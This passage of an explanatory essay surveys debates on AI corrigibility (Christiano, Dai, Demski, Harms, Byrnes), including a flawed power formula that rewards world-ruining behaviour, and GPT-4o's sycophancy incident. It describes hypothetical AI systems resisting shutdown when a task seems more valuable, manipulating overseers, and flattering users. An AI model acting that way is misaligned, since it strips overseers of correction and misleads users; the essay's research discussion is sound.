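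When a company says it trained a chatbot on user preferences, it nearly always means ratings, choices or other elicited preferences. A reader who knows only Christiano's usage could easily think the company had achieved something much more ambitious.

The last row is a problem if Maya is supposed to control her own assistant. Christiano said that "corrigible" is short for "corrigible by X", where X might be a particular physical human. If X is the developer, the assistant could refuse when Maya presses the button and still count as corrigible. Dai concluded that in Christiano's scheme the AI would serve a combination of the user, the developer or overseer, and even law enforcement. He thought the AI was unlikely to respect a user's wish to modify most aspects of it.

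The list also includes Hubinger's use of "act-based corrigibility" in two senses. Dai thought the phrase described a way to achieve corrigibility in the original sense, rather than a type of it. He, Hubinger and Demski looked for better terms but found no good ones, so Dai recommended saying explicitly which meaning one intended.

He later had trouble remembering why the phrase had seemed confusing. He had deliberately tried to hold on to the feeling, but Hubinger's usage had begun to look reasonable to him. He called this the illusion of transparency, in which people who know what a phrase means overestimate how clear it is to everyone else. Christiano may have similarly overestimated how clear "short-term preferences" was.

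In the comments on Hubinger's post, Demski distinguished corrigibility from alignment more sharply. Another commenter had said he liked the kind of corrigibility in which an AI points to the human's goal and accepts correction because correction serves that goal. Demski replied that this was alignment, not corrigibility. He wrote that researchers had coined "corrigibility" to contrast with alignment, because an AI of this kind is safe only if it points to exactly the right thing. An AI that turns off only when it believes Maya would, on reflection, want it to seems aligned in this sense, if all goes well, but not corrigible.

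### Harms against emergent corrigibility

In 2024, the MIRI researcher Max Harms reviewed earlier writing on corrigibility. He agreed with Christiano about the word's broad meaning and shared his hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help people correct it. But he didn't think that training an AI to serve people's short-term preferences would automatically make it corrigible.

One reason is that most of these preferences aren't about corrigibility. Someone who sends a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee. Harms argued that if the robot can serve her preferences better by being a little less corrigible, it will. If it could cure cancer instead, it would, because she would rather have the cure. Christiano could say that this is better than corrigible behaviour. Harms's concern was that the robot would depart from her instructions just as readily when it was wrong about what she preferred.

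He expected early systems to learn only stand-ins for people's preferences, such as spoken approval or body language. Suppose an assistant gives 5 points to turning off when told to and 3 points to finishing its current contract, so it turns off. A year later it can negotiate a contract worth 8 points, so it stays on, even though turning off is still worth 5. To keep it obedient, its designers would have to make turning off when told to worth more than anything else it could achieve, however capable it became.

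Harms also disagreed with Christiano's argument that an AI could easily predict an overseer's objection to manipulation. He wrote that an AI considers a plan because the plan looks good by the AI's own standards, and it may not recognise the plan as manipulation. Even if the AI predicts the objection, it may expect other benefits to outweigh that objection. Christiano had said that an AI that accepts correction only to further its long-term values can't be relied on to keep accepting it. Harms couldn't see why immediate preferences would be any better.

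The reflective reading gives a partial answer. If Maya, on reflection, ranks a working button above any contract, an AI that has learned her ranking correctly will turn off however large the contract is. But there is no such guarantee for an AI with only a rough idea of her ranking, which is the kind Christiano had hoped would correct itself.

Harms's alternative was to train for corrigibility and nothing else. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that an AI's overriding objective should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. The robot then fetches coffee only because following instructions is part of being corrigible.

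Later in 2025, Harms reported serious flaws in his own proposal. The most alarming was in his mathematical definition of a person's power, which the AI was supposed to maximise. In simplified form, it was the average of

v(outcome if her actions express v) − v(outcome if her actions express v′),

where v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random, and v′ stands for her real values in both terms. The idea was that a person has power if acting on some set of values makes the world better by those values.

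Suppose the user can only want tea or coffee, with equal probability. Under v, the preferred drink is worth 10, the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100. An AI that always serves the drink she asks for gets 10 from the first term and loses an average of 5 in the second, so it scores 5. A second AI serves the drink she asks for only when she really wants the other one, and otherwise ruins the world. When v and v′ are the same, both terms are −100 and cancel out. When they differ, it scores 10 − (−100) = 110. Its average is 55, so it scores higher than the first AI. But real people usually ask for what they want, so the second AI would ruin the world.

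Harms recommended abandoning the formula. He also qualified the view, which he had shared with Christiano, that corrigibility is a basin of attraction. An AI can behave in an almost perfectly corrigible way while its design is still far from perfect corrigibility. Small adjustments won't close that gap, and large redesigns might move the AI out of the basin.

Harms had also come to expect the signs of trouble to disappear before the trouble was fixed. If an engine makes a grinding noise, an engineer can work on it until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. She can find out by running the engine, but the first real test of a very powerful AI could be an irreversible disaster, so Harms thought designers would need a much better theory of minds to know what to look for. Christiano's argument that corrigible agents become more corrigible has the same weakness, since overseers can't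 correct errors they no longer notice.

Harms still considered corrigibility the least bad target for anyone determined to build an AI with general human-level abilities, though he thought waiting was almost certainly wiser. There is little evidence on either side. In an interview recorded on 19 October 2025, Harms told Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

### Two cases from deployed chatbots

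OpenAI had trouble with elicited preferences in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. It withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the ratings may not have been the main cause, but the trial showed that users can approve of an assistant that serves them badly.

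*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. Anthropic wants Claude to help people in a way that shows care for their "deep interests and intentions", not merely to please them. It also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. This second aim is close to Christiano's idea of enforcing corrigibility for robustness. Harms thought that documents which balance corrigibility against other goals risk letting those goals overwhelm it. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always behave as intended.

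### Imagined approval

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who looks to the human brain for ideas about AI, wrote *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* to separate approval-direction from amplification, which he has never thought would work. His main example is human pride. Alex takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh (a name Christiano also uses), who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into believing that he is honest. Hugh would be impressed once the trick had worked. But while Alex is still considering the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops it.

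Byrnes suggests that the brain has an innate drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that makes people feel good about plans an admired person would approve of. Demski thought this kind of mechanism could keep an approval-directed agent from brainwashing its overseer. Byrnes thinks something similar may be possible in an AI modelled on the brain.

But Alex seeks the approval of the Hugh he imagines. Byrnes says the admired figure could equally be Jesus or a cartoon character, and that what matters is what Alex believes the figure values. An AI like Alex might therefore keep running when the real Hugh presses the off button, because the imagined Hugh approves of its work. This is another case of Dai's problem of identifying the right person. A commenter asked Byrnes what would correct the AI if the imagined approval diverged from what was actually good.

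The commenter also doubted that the existence of good people shows much about AI, because their limited intelligence may be part of what keeps them safe. If designers limited an AI in the same way, someone could copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes replied that he wanted to learn how brains do certain things, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird. He said that some people stay true to their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when the people they care about most will despise them for it. If a few people sometimes do this, he argued, a brain can do it, and he hoped to find out how.

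He doesn't claim to have a plan. In the comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a very capable AI, though he had no proof that it couldn't. He then spent four months studying how to apply his ideas about human social drives to AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still calls it an unsolved problem to write code that would give an AI good motivations towards other people.
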